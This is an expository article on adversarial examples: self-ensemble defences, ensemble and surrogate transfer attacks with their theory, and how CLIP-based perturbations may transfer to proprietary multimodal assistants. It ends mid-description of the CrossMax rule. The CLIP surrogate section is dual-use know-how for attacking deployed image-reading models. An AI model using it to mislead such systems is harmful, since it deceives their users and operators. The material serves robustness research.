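# Self-ensembles in adversarial defence and attack, and how far their adversarial examples transfer to proprietary multimodal models

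## Adversarial examples, transfer and the two uses of an ensemble

A self-ensemble is a set of variants derived from one neural network. The variants can be its intermediate layers, copies of it with slightly altered weights, or its outputs on resized and noised copies of a picture. In image recognition, attackers and defenders use self-ensembles in opposite ways. Defenders combine the variants' answers so that an attacker who fools one variant gains little. Attackers look for a single change to a picture that fools all the variants at once, because such a change may also fool models they cannot inspect. These include proprietary multimodal models, which are commercial assistants that read both images and text and whose makers do not publish the weights.

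### The perturbation and its budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misreads it. A person still sees a dog in the picture, while the classifier answers "car". Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, wrote the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$. The attacker looks for

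$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon .$$

The maximum norm $\|x' - x\|_{\infty}$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the bound $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

Budgets usually come as fractions of 255, because a digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets each number move by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. A budget of 16/255 doubles the limit to about 6%. The limit applies to each number separately, so an attacker can change all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel image by the full amount.

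Studies of defence and studies of transfer tend to use different perturbation limits. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a self-ensemble defence and tested it at 8/255, the standard limit for that kind of test. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer-based attacks and used 16/255, the common limit in transfer studies. Attackers in transfer studies can therefore change each pixel by twice as much, so a success rate from one kind of study is weak evidence about the other.

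### Searching inside the budget

The usual way to search is projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack for defences. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
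2. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.

In symbols, with $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} J(x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The procedure is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255, just enough to move a pixel value from its starting point to the edge of a 16/255 budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older related method that needs less computation, takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$.

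Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how reliably this search finds the bad cases. They took a handful of images from two small datasets and restarted the search from 100,000 random points inside the budget around each one. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were tightly bunched and had no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The evidence is experimental, and the conjecture also assumes that the gradients are informative. Some defences cause gradient masking, where the gradients mislead the attacker and a weak model looks robust.

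The problem as written describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer $y^{*}$, so they minimise $J(x', y^{*})$ and the step in the update rule changes sign. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer to other models, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 rounds for them, compared with ten for untargeted attacks.

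### Attacks through a surrogate

All of this requires the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attack with full access to the model is a white-box attack. An attacker without that access can query the model many times and learn from its scores or labels, or can build the perturbation on a different, openly available model (the surrogate model) and hope that it also works on the target. Transfer is the perturbation's success on a held-out model, one that was not used to build it.

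Plain iterative attacks transfer badly. Wang and colleagues built untargeted examples on a surrogate, the common image classifier ResNet-50, and tested them on seven other normally trained models. They measured the attack success rate, which for an untargeted attack is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. The iterative attack succeeded on 99.6% of images against ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% against VGG-16, a network of a related design, and only 7.5% against a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. The simpler one-step method succeeded on just 49.2% of images against ResNet-50 but 54.6% against VGG-16, so a more thorough search on the surrogate can make transfer worse. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the search exploits a quirk of the surrogate that other models do not share. To reduce it, they accumulated gradients over the rounds,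 as momentum does in ordinary training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this raised the iterative attack's success rate to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on the transformer without lowering it on ResNet-50.

The same gap appears in tests of defences, which measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the classifier of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 46% of test images under a white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks, so a defence tested only against transfer attacks has faced an easier test.

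### One perturbation against several models

One way to address overfitting to a single surrogate is to use several. The idea goes back to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), who hypothesised in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that an image that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They used 100 images and five classifiers trained on ImageNet (a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes), and gave each image a target label far in meaning from its true label. When they built the targeted examples on a single model, another model gave the target label for between 0% and 4% of them. Building the examples on four models together raised this to between 11% and 46% on the held-out fifth model.

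The comparison is slightly uneven because the ensemble images differed from the originals by a root mean square of about 30 steps out of 255, against about 23 for the single-model images. Liu and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried larger distortions on single models, so the extra distortion probably does not explain the gain. However, the results are limited evidence about smaller budgets. An image with a root mean square change of 30 must contain at least one pixel value that moved by 30 steps or more, nearly twice the maximum change allowed under a 16/255 budget.

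They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service, knowing nothing about its model or training data. Clarifai gave labels close in meaning to the target for 18% of the targeted images built on an ensemble, compared with 2% of those built on VGG-16 alone. The researchers judged closeness themselves because Clarifai's labels did not match ImageNet's.

In its now familiar form the ensemble attack looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that minimises a weighted sum of losses over $K$ models:

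$$\min_{\|\delta\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, J_k(x + \delta, y^{*}), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k} w_k = 1 .$$

For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces $y^{*}$ with the true label $y$ and maximises the loss. Liu and colleagues averaged the models' predicted probabilities and computed a single loss from the average. Dong and colleagues compared averaging the losses, the probabilities and the logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), and averaging the logits worked best in their tests. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the equally weighted sum as a sample average. The attacker wants to raise the expected loss over all the models the attack might face, but cannot compute it and so uses the average over the few models available.

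### Varieties of self-ensemble

The models in these experiments were trained separately, so they form a multi-model ensemble. The formula also applies when $J_k$ is the loss of the $k$-th variant of a single model, and there are several ways to get variants.

| What varies | Where the variants come from |
| --- | --- |
| Layers | A small classifier attached to each intermediate layer gives that layer's own answer |
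| Weights | Copies of the model with small changes to the weights |
| Checkpoints | Versions saved at different moments of one training run |
| Injected noise | Repeated passes through the model, with fresh random noise each time |
| Input scale or crop | The same model applied to resized, shifted or cropped copies of the image |

Fort and Lakshminarayanan use layers, checkpoints and input scale, but not all three in one model. Every version of their defence feeds the network noisy copies of each image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. One version also attaches classifiers to the intermediate layers, and another combines checkpoints from the last three training epochs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes making each copy by shrinking the image, adding noise, enlarging it to full size and adding noise again. The network takes the whole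 stack of copies as one input and makes one prediction, so the copies, unlike the layers, do not cast separate votes.

Authors use "self-ensemble" in different ways. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reserve it for the combined layers, though they remark that the stack of copies is itself a direct form of ensembling. Writers on attacks mostly classify transformed inputs separately, as Wang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues do when they list "input transformation" and "ensemble" attacks as different classes. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) comes closer to the wide usage because it optimises one perturbation over an ensemble of shifted versions of an image.

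From here on, "self-ensemble" has the wide sense, which includes averaging over transformed inputs. If $T_k$ is a transformation such as a crop, then transforming the image and applying the model is itself a function from images to answers, so its loss $J(T_k(x+\delta), y^{*})$ can replace $J_k$ in the sum. Ten crops give ten variants, but these share the same weights and may therefore make the same mistakes, which limits what an attacker or defender can gain from them. Many published attacks combine several models with several crops, and their headline success rates do not show how much each contributed.

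### CLIP as a surrogate for multimodal models

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, whereas an assistant that reads images answers in free text. To attack an assistant through a surrogate, the attacker needs a surrogate that can compare an image with any sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built one and released its weights. Their model, CLIP, has two encoders. One turns an image $I$ into a vector $v_I$, the other turns a text $T$ into a vector $v_T$, and both vectors live in the same space. The score of the pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

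$$\mathrm{score}(I, T) = \cos(v_I, v_T) = \frac{v_I \cdot v_T}{\|v_I\| \, \|v_T\|} .$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises it for images paired with their own captions and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

An attacker can pick a sentence, such as a description of something the picture does not show, and use gradients to change the image so that its vector moves towards the sentence's vector. In the ensemble formula, $J_k$ becomes the negative of the cosine score under the $k$-th encoder or the $k$-th view of the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that such perturbations are generally easy to find, though they tend to look like noise. A perturbation that works on the encoders used to find it may not transfer to other models.

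The argument for using CLIP as a surrogate depends on how engineers build multimodal models. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the design of LLaVA, an open assistant. A CLIP image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small trained module converts these into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model writes the answer. The encoder's weights stay frozen throughout training, so an attacker who has CLIP has the same image encoder as LLaVA, and a perturbation that distorts the encoder's output also distorts what the language model receives. The match is imperfect, because LLaVA's encoder supplies vectors for small patches of the image as well as one for the whole, while the CLIP score depends only on the whole-image vector. The argument is weaker for a proprietary model, because the attacker has to assume that the hidden encoder learned something similar from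 similar data, and can confirm this only by testing the model itself.

### What the defender wants and what the attacker wants

Each variant in an ensemble has a set of perturbations within the budget that fool it. The defender wants these sets to overlap as little as possible, so that when a perturbation fools one variant, the others are still right and can outvote the fooled one. The attacker wants a perturbation that fools every variant, and hopes that it will also fool a model outside the ensemble.

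Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their defence on an observation of the first kind, that when they attacked a network's final answer, its early and middle layers mostly still recognised the original object. Small overlap is not enough for a defender, because the rule for combining the answers also matters. If the logits are simply averaged, an attacker can determine the ensemble's answer by driving a single variant to an extreme score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's aggregation rule, CrossMax, is meant to prevent this.

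Defenders and attackers both want variants that differ. Differences make it harder to find a single perturbation that fools all of them, which helps the defender. If an attacker does find one, it is more useful because it is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one variant. Yao and colleagues give this as the intuitive reason for attackers to choose diverse surrogates.

An attacker has less to prove than a defender. One working perturbation is enough to show that an attack succeeds on an image, while a defender's claim covers every perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst perturbation. A defence that survives a standard set of attacks may still fall to an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of how the defence works.

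## Theory: why attacking many variants should help, and when it stops helping

In an ensemble attack, the surrogates serve as a sample of the models the attacker might face. The theory of these attacks borrows heavily from the theory of ordinary training, which concerns whether a model that fits a sample of images will also fit new ones. In an ensemble attack, the perturbed image takes the place of the model, and the surrogates take the place of the training images.

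### Transferability error

Yao and colleagues turned the analogy into definitions. Suppose the surrogates and the target all come from one population of classifiers $f_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ follow some distribution. Write $z = (x, y)$ for an image and its correct label, and let $\ell$ be a loss that is large when a model is wrong. Then define two averages:

$$L_P(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad L_E(z) = \frac{\ell(f_{\theta_1}(x), y) + \dots + \ell(f_{\theta_N}(x), y)}{N}.$$

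$L_P$ averages the loss over the whole population, and $L_E$, the only one the attacker can compute, averages it over the $N$ surrogates. Let $z^*$ be the image within the budget that has the highest $L_P$, so that it is the most transferable adversarial example available, and let $z$ be the image that maximises $L_E$. The transferability error is the difference

$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z).$$

The error is never negative, and it is zero when the attacker has done as well as anyone could. An attack with zero error can still fail if no perturbation within the budget fools most of the population.

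The error is small whenever the two averages agree. Since $z$ maximises $L_E$, the difference $L_E(z) - L_E(z^*)$ is at least zero, and adding it to the right-hand side gives

$$TE(z) \le \big[L_P(z^*) - L_E(z^*)\big] + \big[L_E(z) - L_P(z)\big] \le 2 \sup_{z} \big|L_P(z) - L_E(z)\big| .$$

If the surrogates' average loss $L_E$ stays within 0.1 of the population's for every allowed image, the image that maximises $L_E$ has a population loss at most 0.2 below the highest any allowed image can reach. If a gradient search stops 0.05 short of the maximum of $L_E$, that gap can be as large as 0.25.

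### Vulnerability and diversity

For labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and the squared loss $(f_\theta(x) - y)^2$, Yao and colleagues split the error into parts. With $\bar f(x)$ for the population's mean output,

$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - \underbrace{(\bar f(x) - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\, f_\theta(x)}_{\text{diversity}} .$$

This is the usual split of an average squared error into a squared bias and a variance. The error falls when the average model is further from the right answer and when the models disagree more. Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, but they add that there is a trade-off, so an attacker can't maximise both.

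There are two reasons to be careful with the advice on diversity. First, the variance in the formula is taken over the whole population of models, so choosing different surrogates can't change how much the population disagrees about a given image. It can only change which image the search finds. Second, the formula measures loss, while attackers usually care about the success rate. Suppose the right answer is $+1$. If every model outputs $-0.5$ on one image, all of them are wrong and the average loss is 2.25. If half the models output $-2$ on a second image and half output $+1$, the mean output is still $-0.5$ and the average loss doubles to 4.5, but half the models are right. The second image has the lower transferability error and half the success rate.

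In practice the diversity term was small. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on three simple image datasets, varying the architecture, the image transformations used in training and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They used these networks to attack a separately trained ResNet-18. Over 20 steps of the attack, the variance was about a tenth of the loss. When they put up to 18 models into a single attack, the success rate rose consistently as they added models. On CIFAR-10, however, the variance sometimes fell, and it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability. In these tests, adding models helped mostly by raising vulnerability.

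### A bound that improves with more surrogates

The decomposition gives no indication of how many surrogates are enough. For that, Yao and colleagues proved an upper bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of surrogates:

$$TE(z) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N} \ln \frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\, H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}, \quad \alpha > 1 .$$

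$\mathcal{R}_N$ is a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a learner can fit noise. Each surrogate gets a random plus or minus sign, and $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how well a single image can combine high loss on the plus models with low loss on the minus models. If such images exist for most sign assignments, an attacker can tailor an image to almost any group of surrogates, so success against one group is weak evidence that the image will fool other models. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues showed that $\mathcal{R}_N$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where the constant grows with the networks' depth and the size of their weights. An attacker can therefore reduce this term by using more surrogates, and simpler ones if the attack is overfitting.

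Simplicity helps the attack only up to a point. When Yao and colleagues capped the size of the weights, the models' average accuracy under attack was 92% with the tightest cap, 78% with a cap ten times looser, and 80% with the loosest. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the middle cap worked best.

The square-root term depends on $\beta$, the largest value the loss can take, and on the Hellinger integral $H_\alpha$. The integral compares the joint distribution of the surrogates' parameters with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It equals 1 for independent surrogates and is larger for dependent ones. Here too the attacker does better with more surrogates, provided they depend little on one another.

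The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The surrogates and the target come from the same population. Yao and colleagues suggest, for example, the population of all classifiers with low error on the task.
- The loss has an upper limit. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has none, so the theorem covers only a capped version of it.
- The joint distribution gives no probability to combinations of surrogates that independent sampling would rule out.

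It does not assume that the surrogates are independent, which is a strength because models trained on similar data tend to be right and wrong on the same images.

The bound is far too loose to use as a forecast. The transferability error can never exceed $\beta$, so the bound adds no information when it is above $\beta$. With independent surrogates, 95% confidence and $\alpha = 2$ (the value in Yao and colleagues' example), the square-root term alone exceeds $\beta$ until $N$ passes 170. Even the most favourable $\alpha$ requires more than 90 surrogates, while typical attacks use fewer than ten. The bound is more useful for identifying what should help than for predicting how fast success rises. Later experimenters proposed a log-linear law for that rise.

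It also shows how dependence can stop the improvement. Yao and colleagues considered a simplified case in which some of the $N$ surrogates are fixed and the rest vary freely among $t$ possible settings. If the fixed share shrinks to zero as the ensemble grows, so does the square-root term. If the fixed share stays constant at $s$, the term levels off at $\beta\sqrt{18\,s \ln t}$, however many surrogates the attacker adds. This is a limit on what the theorem can guarantee, and the actual error may be lower. A second bound, on the expected gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$, also includes a term that is not divided by the number of surrogates, equal to $2\beta$ times another measure of dependence.

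### The common-weakness account

A different explanation starts from the shape of the loss around the adversarial example. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, write $L$ for a loss that the attacker wants to make small, such as the log-probability of the correct label. Each model $f_i$ has a point $p_i$ near the current image $x$ where its own $L$ reaches a local minimum, so $p_i$ is a nearby image that fools that particular model very well. The slope at $p_i$ is zero, and a second-order approximation of the average loss over all models is therefore

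$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[L(f_i(p_i), y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_i)^\top H_i\,(x - p_i)\Big],$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves at $p_i$. Earlier work had found that local minima in neural networks tend to have nearly equal values, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the quadratic part. They bound it by a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i (x-p_i)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big].$$

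An image has a "common weakness" when both factors are small, meaning the loss is flat and the models' minima lie close to the image. Flatness helps because the target's loss surface resembles the surrogates' but is somewhat displaced, and a small displacement that would ruin the attack in a narrow minimum hardly matters in a wide one.

The inequality assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models. It still holds if they are negatively correlated, but it can fail if the models with the sharpest curvature also have the most distant minima. Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat the two as independent without testing this directly.

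To find such points, they modify each round of the attack. The search first takes a backward step, which weakens the attack on the ensemble, and then a small attacking step on each surrogate in turn. The total movement gives the direction of the update. The backward step favours flat regions, because an attack that still works after it does not depend on a precise position. The single-model steps make the surrogates' gradients more alike, and a separate theorem connects this similarity to the distance between the surrogates' minima. The theorem assumes that the gradients sum to zero at the solution, which need not be true when the best image lies at the edge of the perturbation budget.

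The experiments separate the effects of the closeness and flatness steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked 31 held-out classifiers and defences at 16/255. Their surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models (trained on adversarial examples), one of which was a transformer. Against ViT-B/16, an ordinary vision transformer, the closeness step raised the success rate by nearly 30 points over a momentum attack. With only the four ResNets as surrogates, the closeness step lowered success on the same target from 53% to 49%, while the flatness step raised it to 62%. The contrast was larger for XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer, where the full method succeeded on about 72% of images with the mixed surrogates and 18% with the ResNets alone.

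So bringing the surrogates' minima together helps a great deal when one surrogate resembles the target, and can do harm when none does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for the gains on ViT-B/16, but the comparison can't separate architecture from training because both models they removed were adversarially trained. Flatness looks safer, but its theoretical basis is less settled. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) found that flat regions improve transfer and called the theory behind this underexplored. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proved a bound that links flatness to transfer. Flatness is only one of the bound's key components, and another is "adversarial model discrepancy", so a flat loss is not enough by itself in that analysis.

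### An illustration: averaging correlated variants

Both theories favour surrogates that do not share their mistakes, and a small calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose that at one pixel the gradient of each ensemble member is a shared part, which is also useful against the target, plus an idiosyncratic part with variance $v$. Let the correlation between any two members' idiosyncratic parts be $r$. When the attacker averages $T$ members, the shared part stays the same and the variance of the rest becomes

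$$\frac{1}{T^2}\big(Tv + T(T-1)rv\big) = v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{T}\right).$$

Suppose variants of one network have a high correlation of 0.8, because they share its weights, and separately trained models have a correlation of 0.2.

| Members averaged | Variance left, $r = 0.8$ | Variance left, $r = 0.2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.00v$ | $1.00v$ |
| 3 | $0.87v$ | $0.47v$ |
| 10 | $0.82v$ | $0.28v$ |
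| 100 | $0.80v$ | $0.21v$ |

With $r = 0.8$, averaging ten variants of one model leaves $0.82v$, and adding more can't bring it below $0.8v$, because averaging can't remove the error that comes from the shared weights. Averaging three different models leaves about $0.47v$. Even an unlimited number of variants reduces the error only as much as 1.25 independent models would.

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the practical effect of this noise is to push some pixels the wrong way. If the noise is normally distributed and the shared part of the gradient equals one standard deviation of a single member's noise, one model gets the sign wrong 16% of the time. Using ten variants of that model reduces this to 13%, and using three different models reduces it to 7%.

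The calculation also applies to the many attacks that use both kinds of ensemble. Three models with ten variants each leave about $0.41v$, compared with $0.47v$ for the three models alone. The 27 extra members bring a modest improvement but require roughly ten times as much computation per step.

The values 0.8 and 0.2 are not measurements, but the general pattern has some support. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) compared the gradients of different classifiers and found them closer when the architectures were more similar, and extremely different between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues remark that self-ensembled surrogates are typically less effective than ordinary ones, but that claim needs its own measurements.

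The calculation also helps with a dispute that Yao and colleagues describe. Some researchers make surrogates more diverse, while others reduce the differences between their gradients, and both groups report better transfer. Chen, Yin and colleagues take the second approach. Their attack gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients also work against the other surrogates, and it discards the gradient at pixels where the surrogates strongly disagree. On CIFAR-10, with two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates, it beat an earlier variance-reducing attack by more than 15% on average. The two strategies are compatible if they apply at different stages. An attacker can first choose models that differ, so that their errors are less correlated, and then follow only the directions on which they agree.

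### When the target is unlike the surrogates

The illustration assumed that the target shares the common part of the gradient. The attacker cannot guarantee this from the surrogates alone. They can measure how similar the surrogates are to one another, but the attack's success depends on how well the surrogates correlate with the target, which the attacker does not have. Yao and colleagues assume that the surrogates and the target come from a single population, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues likewise treat the surrogates as a sample from the set of all models.

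Under this assumption, a self-ensemble that feeds random crops to one ResNet-50 samples only from the population of crops fed to that network. A bound for that population supports transfer to new crops on the same ResNet-50, but not to a different network. For transfer to other networks, the attacker must also assume that they react to the image much as the ResNet-50 does.

A deployed system can differ from the assumed population in several ways, and using variants of one model helps with some of these differences more than others.

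**Resizing.** A system may shrink or crop an image before its encoder processes it. If the perturbation alternates between $+16$ and $-16$ in a chessboard pattern and the system averages each two-by-two block of pixels, the perturbation cancels completely, however many full-size surrogates it fooled. Self-ensembles are well suited to this problem because the attacker optimises over resized and cropped copies of the image, which sample the kinds of preprocessing the system might apply. An ensemble of different models that all read the image at one size lacks this variation. The benefit extends only to transformations similar to those the attacker tried.

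If a proprietary model's hidden encoder is closely related to CLIP, CLIP variants may be a reasonable sample of the possible targets. If it has a different architecture, the results with ResNet-only surrogates suggest that attacks may transfer poorly, and adding more crops will not make up for the missing architecture. The theorems also assume the same loss on the surrogates and the target, but an attacker who lowers a CLIP score wants to change a sentence that a language model writes. A large change in the encoder's output may have little effect on that sentence.

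Two networks with the same architecture can have quite different weaknesses if one went through adversarial training or learned from other data. Yao and colleagues suggest taking the population to be all models with low error on the task, which may include both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. The theorem would then cover an average over the two kinds, but the attacker faces one system, which may be of the kind that is rarer and harder to attack.

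An attacker can check for some of these problems by leaving one surrogate out of the search and testing the image on it, as Liu and colleagues did with their fifth classifier. That only tests transfer to the kinds of model the attacker already has.

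## Laboratory tests of a self-ensemble defence

Shared mistakes among variants of one network are an even more basic problem for a defender than for an attacker, because combining the variants' answers doesn't help if one perturbation fools them all. A self-ensemble defence therefore needs to make the variants fail differently. An early attempt used random noise to do this.

### Random Self-Ensemble

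Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, put a noise layer before every convolution layer of an image classifier. The noise layer adds fresh random numbers to whatever passes through it, so each pass through the network amounts to a slightly different model. To classify an image $x$ with weights $w$, the defender runs $n$ passes with noise $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ and adds up the predicted probabilities:

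$$p = \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{\epsilon_j}(w, x).$$

The ensemble predicts the class with the highest total. It needs no extra memory, and its accuracy on unattacked images stopped improving at about ten passes.

The network has to train with the noise too. When Liu, Cheng and colleagues added it only at test time, accuracy fell to about 20% even without an attack. Training with noise lowers the average loss of the noisy models, which, for the usual logarithmic loss, is an upper bound on the loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction.

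The tests used CIFAR-10 images and the C&W attack, which balances the size of the perturbation against its success. A larger value of the constant $c$ favours success over small changes. At $c = 0.03$ the defended network classified 86% of images correctly, against 48% for the best earlier defence in the comparison and 9% for an undefended network. At $c = 0.2$ the defended network's accuracy was 35%. These figures aren't comparable with tests that limit each pixel's change to 8/255, because the C&W attack has no fixed limit.

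Averaging helped only against weaker attacks. Fifty passes beat a single pass by about 8 points when $c$ was below 0.4, but a single pass did better once $c$ exceeded 1. Liu, Cheng and colleagues conjecture that a strong attack fools most of the noisy models, so the group is wrong more often than any one member. Simple arithmetic supports this. With 11 independent passes, the majority is right 75% of the time if each pass is right with probability 0.6, but only 25% of the time if that probability is 0.4.

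Liu, Cheng and colleagues also write that one purpose of the noise at test time is to disturb the gradients that attackers rely on. They let the attack take the randomisation into account, which makes the test fairer, but it is still hard to tell a defence that works partly by disturbing gradients from one that only masks them. The same problem arose with a more ambitious defence seven years later.

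### Four resolutions in one input

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the later defence in August 2024 and presented it as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It combines noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, classifiers on the intermediate layers, and the CrossMax aggregation rule. The results below are their original claims, which later papers have revised downwards. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) concluded that the defence is not robust. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) gave a preliminary figure of more than 20% on a dataset where the original claim was 46% to 48%.

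The idea for the input came from human vision. A person's eyes constantly make small involuntary movements, and sharpness falls off away from the centre of gaze, so the brain receives a stream of shifted and blurred versions of the same object. An ordinary classifier receives one sharp frame. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspect that the stream makes people harder to fool. They point to an earlier experiment in which adversarial images partly fooled people, but only those who saw them very briefly.

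To imitate this, they process each 32 by 32 pixel image as follows:

1. Make four copies, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and enlarge the small ones back to 32.
2. Add random noise to each copy, both at its reduced size and at full size. Shift it by up to three pixels in each direction, and slightly change its contrast and the strength of its colours at random.
3. Stack the copies as 12 colour channels in place of the usual three, enlarge the stack to the 224 by 224 pixels that the network expects, and classify it in one go.

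The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one passage and 0.2 in another, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Both are large compared with the perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.03.

The coarse copies might help because shrinking an image averages out fine noise. Suppose an attacker moves each pixel value up or down by 8 in a pattern that looks like random noise, and shrinking the image to 4 by 4 pixels averages each block of 64 pixels. Most of the changes cancel, so a typical block average moves by only about $8/\sqrt{64} = 1$. The attacker can move the average by the full 8 only by pushing all 64 pixels the same way, which produces a broad lighter or darker patch. A perturbation that works at every resolution therefore needs large-scale structure as well as fine detail.

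Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with a ResNet-152, a deep version of the common ResNet design, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They gave it a new first layer for the 12 channels and a new last layer for the CIFAR classes, then trained the whole network for ten epochs (passes through the training images) at a small learning rate and three more at a tenth of that rate.

Robustness depended strongly on the learning rate. Networks trained at higher rates could reach good accuracy on clean images but have little robustness, and robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined. The stacked input therefore does not guarantee robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan have no firm explanation for this.

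### Attacks that stay near one layer

The second ingredient is based on an experiment with intermediate layers. Early layers of a deep network respond to edges and textures, while later ones respond to parts of objects and whole objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted to know whether, when a network labels an image of a dog "car", its earlier layers also represent the image as a car.

They kept the weights of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 fixed and attached a linear classifier to each layer. The classifier for layer $l$ takes $h_l(X)$, the list of numbers that the layer produces for image $X$, and computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. They trained these classifiers on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean images rose from layer to layer.

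They then attacked the network's final answer on 128 images at 8/255, each time aiming for a chosen wrong class. Accuracy collapsed at the end of the network but fell only slightly at most of the earlier layers. The average probability of the target class also rose only in the very last layers, so most of the network still processed an attacked image of a dog much as it would any other image of a dog.

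A second experiment used 512 attacks to target other layers in turn. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, and the damage to other layers depended on their distance from it. Attacks on early layers mostly left the middle and late layers correct, attacks on middle layers left the early and late layers correct, and attacks on late layers seldom affected the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough split into early, middle and late layers and call the effect adversarial layer decorrelation.

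Each of these attacks targeted a single layer, so the experiment shows only that a perturbation built for one layer seldom fools distant ones. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for a perturbation that fools all the layers at once, and the decorrelation does not rule out one within the budget.

In a test closer to that question, they attacked the layers' combined predictions, for the ResNet and for a vision transformer with ImageNet weights. The last layer alone and a plain average of all layers both lost their robust accuracy at around 3/255, while CrossMax kept some up to 5/255. That improvement still falls short of the standard 8/255, so the layers of an ordinary network do not seem to provide enough protection by themselves.

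### How CrossMax combines the answers

An attacker can sway a plain average of logits by driving just one member of the ensemble to an extreme score. Taking the highest score for each class would be worse.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan borrowed their remedy from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An extravagant bid therefore does not set the price. In the same spirit, CrossMax scores each class by a middling or near-top value instead of the highest one. It has three steps:

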